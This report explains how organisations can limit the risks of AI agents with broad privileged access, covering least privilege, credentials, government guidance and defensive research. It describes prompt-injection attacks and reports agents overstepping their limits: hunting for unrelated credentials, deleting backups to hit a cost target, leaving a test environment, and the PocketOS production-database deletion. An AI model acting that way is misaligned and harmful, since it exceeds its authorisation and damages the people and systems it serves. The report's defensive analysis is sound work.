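# Safeguarding AI systems that hold broad privileged access to computer systems

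## What privileged access gives an AI agent and how harm follows

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. A privilege is a right to read, change, run or delete something on a computer system. Companies have given agents privileges ranging from reading one person's calendar to administering the servers a business runs on. When an agent has broad privileges, a single wrong command can erase a production database, meaning one that customers depend on.

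Broad privileged access for AI agents has quickly become ordinary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering report on its Claude models, describes it as routine for an agent to have enough access to take down an internal company service, and adds that the company would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier. But in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the same month, six government cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

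### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* says, but most working definitions describe the same components. The model takes in and produces text, and cannot read or change a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Tools are the functions the harness can run, such as a web browser, a database connection or a shell (a program that executes typed commands). A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and carries privileges.

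*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model calling tools in a loop. In one example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a call to the email search, and the harness runs the search under the user's credential and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then calls a tool to open certain messages and another to write the file. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call.

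The mail server in this example checks only the credential, so it handles the search the same way whether the user wanted it, the model misread the request, or a line in a stranger's email prompted it. The credential's privileges therefore limit what can go wrong more than anyone's intentions do.

On a single machine, the operating system attaches privileges to user accounts, and a program normally runs with the privileges of the account that started it. An agent that a developer starts can therefore read and change whatever the developer can. Under an administrator's account, it can also alter the operating system, including the security software and the logs. In a cloud account, servers, storage and databases are created, resized and deleted by commands sent over the internet, so whoever holds a key with enough privileges can delete them all from anywhere in the world. Across a network,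 privileges depend on which machines can reach one another and which credentials each accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when agents' environments are poorly separated, a compromise in one can spread to others.

A modest privilege can also lead to broader ones. An agent that can read the files on a laptop can use any cloud key stored in them to do whatever that key allows. An estimate of an agent's blast radius (everything that a single failure or compromise can damage) therefore has to account for the credentials the agent can find as well as those it was given.

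Agents tend to hold more access than a given task needs because someone sets up their access before the task is known. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its instructions later, in ordinary language, and each one may require different access. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track bugs. The task requires access only to that page and its comment box, but a browser agent working in the user's logged-in session can reach everything else the user can.

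### Four kinds of broad access

Coding agents are the most common case. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's customers. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine with access to the files, the shell and the network, and the company considers agents without that access to be of limited use. Developers' machines often hold cloud keys too. Some agents in the sample deploy fixes to production web applications, so they change the systems that run the code as well as writing it.

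An IT administration agent does less varied work but has wider access. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes one with broad write access across the file system so it can install security patches on company devices. Such broad access is hard to avoid because patches replace parts of the system that ordinary users may not change, and every device needs them.

Security agents look for intruders and weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists threat detection, automated vulnerability scanning, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and cloud security among the uses organisations may adopt. An agent that looks for intruders needs to read logs from across the organisation. If it also responds to what it finds, it must be able to disconnect machines or disable accounts, and a false alarm then causes some of the same damage as an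 attack.

Research agents inside AI laboratories write experiments, repair computing infrastructure and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and that some researchers ran four or more agents at once, which started subagents of their own. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Anthropic had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. These agents work on the systems that produce and test the next models, so a fault can affect those models as well as the company's present operations.

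### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model (one that pursues a goal of its own). Overeagerness and misalignment can be treated as one cause, because both lead an agent to exceed its scope, meaning the systems and actions its operator has authorised for a task. That leaves three causes, and faulty or compromised components, which the government guidance emphasises, are a fourth.

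An agent can cause harm by mistake even when the instruction is genuine, the credential is valid and nobody is attacking the system. For example, a developer might ask an agent to delete some old test databases, one of which has held live customer orders for a year because a colleague once took a shortcut. Its name ends in "test", so the agent deletes it with the others. In a related case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though it could have belonged to someone else.

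**Manipulation.** In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one body of text, with no reliable division between them. Injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges induces to misuse its own. For example, a contractor with no access to payroll files a helpdesk ticket about a broken printer and adds, in small grey type, an instruction to attach the current salary list to the reply. The IT agent that handles tickets can open the payroll folder, so when it follows the instruction, the contractor receives the list.

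Developers cannot train models to ignore every instruction that arrives this way, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent could not learn to use a tool if the tool's documentation had no influence on its behaviour. Training has still helped. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on one prompt injection benchmark, and in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. However, in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, and the model's defences are based on what the user wants.

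An agent may pursue its goal beyond the scope it was authorised to act in. For example, a company tells an agent to cut its cloud bill by 20% and authorises it to shut down idle servers. The idle servers cost very little, but backups are the largest item on the bill, so the agent deletes the backups and reports a saving of 30%. The agent correctly identifies the backups before deleting them, which distinguishes this case from an honest mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts.

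Real cases tend to look like ordinary problem-solving carried too far. In one entry from Anthropic's log, an agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching the machine for other credentials without asking. When it described auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tests every release for them. For the person granting access, whether an agent was misaligned or trying to help may matter less than it seems, since it has used someone else's credentials either way. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

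**A faulty or compromised component.** Suppose an agent shuts down servers that no team owns, and uses a supplier's online tool to look up the owners. The supplier releases a faulty update, and the tool starts reporting half the company's servers as ownerless. The agent reasons correctly from this information and shuts them down. An attacker who controls the tool could cause the same result on purpose, and could also carry out prompt injection by putting instructions in the tool's replies. If the tool is remote, its operator can change it at any time after a customer has approved it.

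Harm can start with a minor component. In a scenario from the government guidance, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent and gains the agent's excessive privileges, which include changing contracts and approving payments. The attacker's actions appear in the audit logs as normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

### Speed, scale and identical copies

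People with administrator rights also make mistakes and exceed their instructions, and organisations have long experience of dealing with that, but some of that experience applies only when work happens at human speed. A person who begins deleting the wrong folders may notice after the second one, or a colleague may ask about it. An agent can issue its next command within seconds, with nobody watching much of the time. Anthropic reports that half of Claude Code's turns (the work between a human message and the next pause) last under about 45 seconds, but that by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

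Scale matters because rare failures stop being rare when there are enough chances for them. The expected number of failures in a day is the number of agents, multiplied by the actions each takes, multiplied by the chance that any one action fails. Take an organisation with 2,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, and assume that one action in 100,000 is a destructive mistake:

2,000 × 500 × 1/100,000 = 10 destructive mistakes a day.

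The same rate looks excellent when only one agent is considered. One agent makes such a mistake about once in 200 days, so a team that tried one for 30 days would have an 86% chance of seeing none. To get the whole organisation down to one a year, the rate would have to fall to one in 365 million, or something would have to stop most of the mistakes before they did damage.

The failure rate in this example is invented, but the volume is modest for a large laboratory. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 700 of 32 million decisions a day. Some of those blocks will be false alarms, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed, so it does not measure how many destructive mistakes the agents made. OpenAI counts whole runs of its internal coding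 agents instead of single decisions. SecurityBrief reports tens of millions of runs over five months and about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from the company's deliberate tests.

Most actions can be undone, which limits the damage. Anthropic's study of customers' tool calls found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude made the classifications and the sample covers all kinds of use, most of it low-risk. At that rate, the million daily actions in the example would still include 8,000 irreversible ones.

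An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Ten mistakes a day on average could mean ten scattered mistakes every day, or 2,000 at once on one day in 200. A misleading file name that fools one of 2,000 human administrators will not fool them all, because they have different training and habits, but 2,000 copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Their outputs vary because models choose their words partly at random, but an ambiguous instruction or a faulty tool that causes one copy to make a mistake is likely to affect many. An organisation with good backups can recover from scattered mistakes, but 2,000 at once might destroy the backups too. One advantage of copies over people is that a correction to the model or the harness can reach every agent at once.

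The multiplication also doesn't work for manipulation, where failures aren't a matter of chance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker will look for the 1% of cases where it fails and exploit them.

An organisation first decides whether the agent should have the access, then limits its permissions and credentials, isolates it from other systems, and checks the models, tools and packages it depends on. Next, it tests the agent and releases it in stages. Once the agent is at work, the organisation requires approval for individual actions, monitors the agent, and keeps the means to stop it and recover.

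## Deciding whether an agent should have the access

Whoever grants an agent access has to judge what the agent could do with it, since nobody yet knows what it will do. They start by listing every credential and service the agent can reach. For each entry, they write down the worst action it allows, who that action would harm and whether the organisation could undo it. They then choose among four arrangements: an ordinary script in place of the agent, read-only access, work on a copy, or write access to production systems.

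### Listing what the agent can reach

The list covers the credentials that the organisation plans to give the agent and any others the agent could find, such as passwords in old chat messages or a browser session that someone left logged in. Users also give agents their own credentials, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has seen people share too many, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

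Services that the agent can reach only through another service are easier to miss. A coding agent with no cloud key can still change the live product if it can save files to a shared code store and the company's deployment software releases whatever is saved there. An agent that can edit a spreadsheet of prices can change invoices if the billing program reads that spreadsheet. For each service on the list, it helps to ask which other systems accept the same credential and which programs act on what the agent writes. The same questions apply to each service this adds, until no new ones turn up.

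An agent can find and use an exposed credential quickly. In an incident Microsoft described in November 2026, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that protects secrets. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cautions that this single case doesn't show how quickly agents usually act. Still, in this incident, a security team that took five minutes to answer an alert would have been too late.

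The list also goes out of date. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents later came to rely on its output. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends an inventory of every agent, its owner and its access. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a security company, but naming an owner does give someone the job of updating the list.

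### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

The government guidance asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate, because a new agent has no record and a short trial will usually miss rare mistakes. NIST staff have the same difficulty with least privilege, the rule that a program or person holds only the privileges its present task needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to apply the rule to an agent whose actions cannot be fully predicted. It is safer to assume that the worst action will happen at some point and work out the consequences.

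Some actions are easy to undo, such as editing a document that has a version history. An organisation can undo others only in part, or only for a while. Suppose a shop takes 300 orders an hour, backs them up at 2 a.m. every day and keeps each backup for 30 days. If an agent erases the orders at 6 p.m., the backup restores all except the 4,800 placed in the last 16 hours. If the agent instead corrupts a few records and nobody notices until day 40, the shop has no clean copy left. An organisation cannot undo some actions at all, such as sending an email that customers have since read or exposing medical records that a stranger has copied.

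Read permissions also need to be sorted by whether the harm they allow can be undone. An agent with read-only access to customer records can't damage them, but if it can also send messages or open web pages, it can disclose them, and a backup can't undo a disclosure. Reversibility also depends on the agent's other permissions. A company with a backup can recover from the deletion of a database, but an agent that can delete both can make the loss permanent.

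### Choosing among the four arrangements

An ordinary script suits work that follows rules someone can write down in advance. It can still delete the wrong thing, but it behaves the same way each time, a programmer can read it before it runs, and it doesn't follow instructions hidden in a customer's message. An agent can write the script, as long as a person reviews it and only the script gets the credential. The government guidance also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

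Read-only access is enough when the agent only has to produce a report or a recommendation. Working on a copy suits tasks that involve many changes and some judgement, because staff can compare the copy with the original before they apply anything. The copy holds the same private information as the original, so it needs the same protection against disclosure. Write access to production is for work that has to take effect immediately or cannot be done properly on a copy.

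Suppose an online shop wants an agent to maintain its customer database. The agent would delete accounts that customers closed more than two years ago, find out why searches are slow, merge duplicate records and correct addresses when customers write in. The database team proposes to run it on a company server with an administrator's login. The table lists what the agent could then reach.

| What the agent can reach | Worst action | Who suffers | Can the shop undo it? |
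|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, through the administrator's login | Erase every record | Customers and the shop | Mostly, from last night's backup |
| The same records, with an open internet connection | Send names and addresses to an outsider | Customers | No |
| A list of outgoing emails, which a mail program sends every five minutes | Send every customer a false notice | Customers and the shop | No |
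| A cloud key in a file on the same server | Delete the database and its backups | Customers and the shop | No |

The team had asked only for the first row. The cloud key in the last row also changes the answer in the first row, because the backup is useless if the agent can use that key to delete it. None of the four jobs needs the key, so the shop should move it off the server whatever else it decides.

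How much access an agent needs to a customer database depends on the job. Deleting old closed accounts follows a fixed rule, so a script can do it. To investigate slow searches, the agent needs to see the search timings and table structure, but not the customers' details. Merging duplicate records takes judgement, because two records for "J. Smith" may belong to different people. The agent can work on a copy of the database, on a machine with no connection to the internet or the mail program, and list the merges it proposes. Staff check the list, then a script makes the approved merges and keeps the old records for 90 days.

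Correcting addresses is the only job that needs write access to production, and it needs only the address field. If the shop keeps each previous address, the worst the agent can still do is send parcels to the wrong homes until somebody notices. The shop can then restore the addresses, though it may not get every parcel back. It might reasonably accept that risk for addresses but not for bank details.

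### The Five Eyes guidance and the case for wider access

The six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance come from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sort the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires, or when someone steals its credentials and poses as it.
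- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up. In one scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component.
- Behaviour risks include misread instructions, harmful shortcuts and deception by the agent.
- Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another, so that one agent's invented answer becomes another's input.
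- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them caused an error.

Their advice is never to grant broad access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the agent that merges the shop's customer records, even if it worked on a copy.

The guidance is not binding, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency among the six, presents it as recommendations. A disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, and excludes liability for losses from relying on it. The agencies also leave room for riskier work, since they recommend approval by a person as well as by several agents before an agent takes a high-stakes action.

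Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put more weight on the benefits. On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the agency wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. The agency did not withdraw the May guidance and urged organisations to read it. But "begin with" low-risk tasks is less restrictive than "only" low-risk tasks, and an organisation that wants to widen access can cite the later wording.

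Cyber defence is the best argument for giving an agent broad privileged access. If an intruder can reach a company's secrets in five minutes, an agent that can only raise an alarm has to wait for a person, who may be asleep. An agent that can disconnect a laptop might stop the intrusion. It will sometimes disconnect the wrong one, but staff can reconnect it. Wiping a laptop would be much harder to undo, so a company could reasonably let the agent disconnect laptops but not wipe them.

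Another argument is that firms already grant broad access and find it useful. Anthropic's account of its own practice, described earlier, is the clearest example. Fisher (2026) writes in *Back to the Future* that enterprises are deploying agents rapidly, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that agents often reach sensitive data under shared or borrowed credentials. None of these sources measures how many firms grant broad access or how often it goes wrong.

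Some firms may have given agents broad access without ever deciding to. NIST points out that API keys, which let one program use another, are notorious for granting too much access, and that newer systems often still assign rights by broad job roles. The wide use of broad access therefore shows that it is convenient, but is weak evidence that it is safe or that the work required it.

### When several agents work together

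An inventory for one agent can miss what several agents could do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to check for this before deployment. It extends least privilege from what an agent may do itself to what it could bring about through other agents.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions below it and departments below those. The distance between actions a and b depends on where their resources sit in the tree:

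d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for the more sensitive resource. Actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. In Parisel's example, wire transfers belong to Finance and a software release manifest belongs to Engineering. Both departments are in Operations, which is at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For resources with the same F in different top-level divisions, it is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

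One agent can influence another by writing something the other reads or by communicating with it directly. The model records this influence as a link when the privileges involved differ by at least a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach through such links.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every link, and no group of agents forms a forbidden combination. In one such combination, an agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. Each agent's permissions look reasonable separately, but together they let the first agent influence the approval of its own request.

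Parisel proves two main results. First, the distance measure is consistent, meaning that the distance between two resources never exceeds the larger of their distances to any third resource. The limit on F ensures that sensitivity never outweighs a higher boundary in the tree. Second, any forbidden combination the company has found will still be found if it makes the check stricter by lowering the threshold, or wider by examining a larger group of agents. Neither result shows that a system that passes the check is safe.

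The analysis also assumes that the company has described its resources, sensitivities and approval rules correctly, and that these stay fixed while the agents work. Its only demonstration uses an invented company with ten agents. The largest gap for the person granting access is that reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The theory can help find dangerous links between agents, but the inventory still needs its column recording what the organisation can undo.

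### NIST's work on agents in December 2026

By December 2026, NIST, whose security publications many organisations use as a reference, had published principles for agents but was still working on detailed guidance on applying them. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026) and invited comments on agent security and on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew more than 600 responses. The programme entry for Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the project to demonstrate the paper's ideas as "planned".

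*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with example set-ups to show organisations how to apply the tenets.

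On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, a type of credential used by agents and much other software. It is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* listed single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses, but the project page still describes the adapted controls as forthcoming and offers an outline for predictive AI.

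*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, is the closest document to a procedure for granting access. Its voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include a structured risk assessment before deployment, and deployment should go ahead only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied. Parnes objects that the practices leave out identity and tokens. Until the practice guide appears, organisations have to turn NIST's principles into specific permissions themselves.

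## Limiting permissions and credentials

Once an organisation has decided what an agent is for, it has to turn that decision into specific permissions. It starts from the rule of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions the job requires. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied this rule to every program and user to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also asked for complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access instead of trusting a program after its first one.

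Organisations rarely limited even ordinary software to the permissions it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Much of that excess did no harm because nobody used it, but an AI agent might use it when looking for a way to finish its task.

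The rule is even harder to follow with agents, because they receive tasks in ordinary language after someone has set up their access, and no developer has written a policy for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests to an email assistant. "Email Alice an update" requires the tool that sends mail, but "Summarise my unread emails" doesn't. A policy that allows both requests would leave the tool available during the second, when an instruction hidden in one of the emails could make the assistant send the whole inbox to a stranger.

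Sometimes even the request doesn't contain enough information to determine which permissions the agent needs. If a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, nobody can list the permissions until the agent has opened the email, and by then it may have read an attacker's text.

### A GitHub token with about 40 tools

Parkinson and colleagues describe a setup that many developers will recognise. A developer connects a coding agent to GitHub, which stores code in repositories, and signs the agent in with a classic personal access token that covers repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools in every repository the developer can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

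The developer then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. This takes two read-only tools, so the task needs two pairings of a tool with a repository. If the developer can reach 50 repositories and each tool works in all of them, the token allows 2,000 such pairings, 800 of which can change something.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token gave it more access than the task needed. A newer kind of GitHub token, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But the developer's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after may involve another repository. A developer who has to make a new token for every request will probably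 go back to one with broader access.

### Five places to cut an agent's privileges

The simplest way to limit an agent's permissions is to shorten the list of tools the harness shows the model. For the summary, the harness can offer the two reading tools and leave out the other 38. This is easy to do but coarse, because the agent either lacks a tool it may need or can use it for any purpose. Shi and colleagues tested a defence that selects tools before the task starts. With this defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with rules about how the agent may use each tool.

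Hiding a tool from an agent does not reduce what the agent's credential allows. An agent with a shell and a copy of a GitHub token can send commands to GitHub without using any of the listed tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of software kits for building agents, found that the kits it examined included a way to restrict tools but did not check by default whether each call was authorised.

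A system that checks each call can take into account where the agent is in its task. Opening a public code change is reasonable while the agent is repairing a build, but suspicious once the agent has read private code that the task didn't require. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that security has to be decided when the agent makes each call, because a valid credential doesn't show that the user delegated the action.

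The check can also cover a call's arguments, the details the agent fills in, such as which repository to read or how much money to send. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes tokens that list the permitted actions and the resources they apply to, so the service refuses any other call before running it. The researchers wrote these lists themselves for each task. An organisation with thousands of different requests a day would need another way to produce them.

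Even a permitted call may return more data than the task needs. An AI support agent checking a delivery needs only the date, but a query for the order might also return the customer's address and purchase history. If the tool removes this extra data before the model reads the response, the agent cannot disclose it.

Finally, an agent may start subagents, and the harness has to determine which permissions each inherits. If they all get the main agent's token, a subagent sent to read one web page can also delete a repository. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a harness called CapScope that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any text from the repository. The main agent proposes how much authority each subagent gets within that limit. It can still give a subagent more than its part of the work requires.

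### Identities and credentials

NIST's tenets call for each agent to have its own identity. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance gives the same advice and adds that each agent should have a written purpose. Microsoft sells identity software, but sharing accounts does cause practical problems. If ten agents share an account, the log shows that the account deleted a file but not which agent did it, and disabling the account stops all ten. The organisation should also decide in advance whether an agent acts under its own permissions or a user's, because that determines who has to approve the action.

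The guidance recommends roles that match small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket. Microsoft describes how roles otherwise grow when a team gives an agent read access across a system because that is quick, then asks it to fix the problems it finds, grants it broad write access, and never revisits that decision.

Microsoft suggests giving an agent a permanent identity but granting it extra privileges only temporarily. GitHub already lets an app obtain a suitable credential, a token that works only for named repositories and permissions. The token expires after one hour, so anyone who finds it in a log the next morning can't use it.

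Most such credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A service can instead require proof that the caller also holds a separate private key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested this arrangement in eight cases, including a stolen token without its key, and the service handled all eight correctly. The tests covered one implementation, so they are weak evidence of how well a whole company would manage its keys.

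*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists several drawbacks of these measures: they require systems to issue and manage the tokens, narrow permissions make some tasks harder, and a mistake in a policy can break legitimate work or create a new vulnerability.

The model doesn't need to see the credential. In the GitHub example, the model can write a request to list the issues, and a separate tool server can add the token before passing the request on. The model never reads the token, so a hidden instruction cannot cause the model to paste it into a message. The agent can still misuse any tool the server offers, because the server applies the token's full authority to every request it accepts. The precaution also fails if the agent can open a file that contains another copy of the token.

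### The PocketOS deletion

A token in a file led to the loss of a production database at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to an account its founder, Jer Crane, published in April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. To fix it, the agent set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

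PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) also accepted it for other operations, including deleting storage. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, but it held the production data. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single command that required no confirmation.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked the delay Railway applied to other deletions, and that the company had since added the delay to that part.

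If the token had worked only for domains, the command would have failed regardless of who found the token or what the agent believed about the volume. The other measures would have helped less. Hiding tools would have made no difference, since the agent wrote the command itself. A one-hour token would have helped only if it had already expired, because the deletion took just nine seconds. Backups stored elsewhere under a different credential would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have made it far less serious.

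PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but it could issue a narrower one only if Railway offered that option. Applying least privilege therefore depends partly on what suppliers offer. Railway's delay gives customers time to reverse a deletion but doesn't by itself reduce what a token can do.

### Which tool agents choose when a narrower one would do

The PocketOS agent sought more authority when something failed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this unnecessarily. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones, such as administrator access or a way to skip validation. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own.

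The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to privilege, such as connection errors. A model had five turns and could retry a tool, switch to another or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the 11 models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Faults greatly increased the use of broad tools, even among models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Tasks involving servers and cloud services produced some of the highest rates. Claude 4.6 Sonnet made over-privileged choices in 7.1% of these tasks and in none of the business scenarios.

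General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One method cut a small Qwen model's harmful behaviour on a separate test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests apparently doesn't teach a model to use less privilege on harmless ones. Training aimed directly at tool choice greatly improved Qwen3-8B's choices with little loss of general ability, but the model still chose too much privilege in 27.0% of cases.

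In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models to test whether the models chose over-privileged tools because they lacked information about each tool's privilege. Labelling each tool with its privilege reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and the best combination of model and prompt completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%.

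The scenarios were designed so that a narrow tool could always finish the job, which may not be true in a live system. They still show that an organisation shouldn't give an agent both narrow and broad tools and rely on it to pick the narrow ones. Some components also come with more privileges than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) identified 6,590 over-privileged packages among 68,312 "skills", bundles of instructions and code that users add to agents.

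### How Progent, MiniScope and PAuth set limits

Several research systems try to write the missing policy for each task and enforce it outside the agent's model. Progent does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as reading only the 20 most recent emails.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules. It applies the prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
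3. After a call, a language model decides whether the rules may need to change. It makes that first decision without seeing the tool's reply, which an attacker might control. If the answer is yes, it reads the reply and drafts new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the old rules with the new ones.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

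A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

in other words, when every call the new rules allow was already allowed. Anything else needs approval. Suppose Alice's email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Adding the Slack tool widens the policy, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has looked up Alice's account name, limiting messages to that account narrows the policy and needs no approval. If a later email persuades the language model to allow messages to an attacker, the solver detects the wider policy even though the model has been fooled.

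Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on one and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other. These figures are for the case where a careless user approves every request to widen the policy. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attacks succeeded on the first collection. Only 6% of policy changes in that collection needed approval, but a long task with many changes could still require several approvals. The main experiments used GPT-4o, an older model that was easy to attack. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

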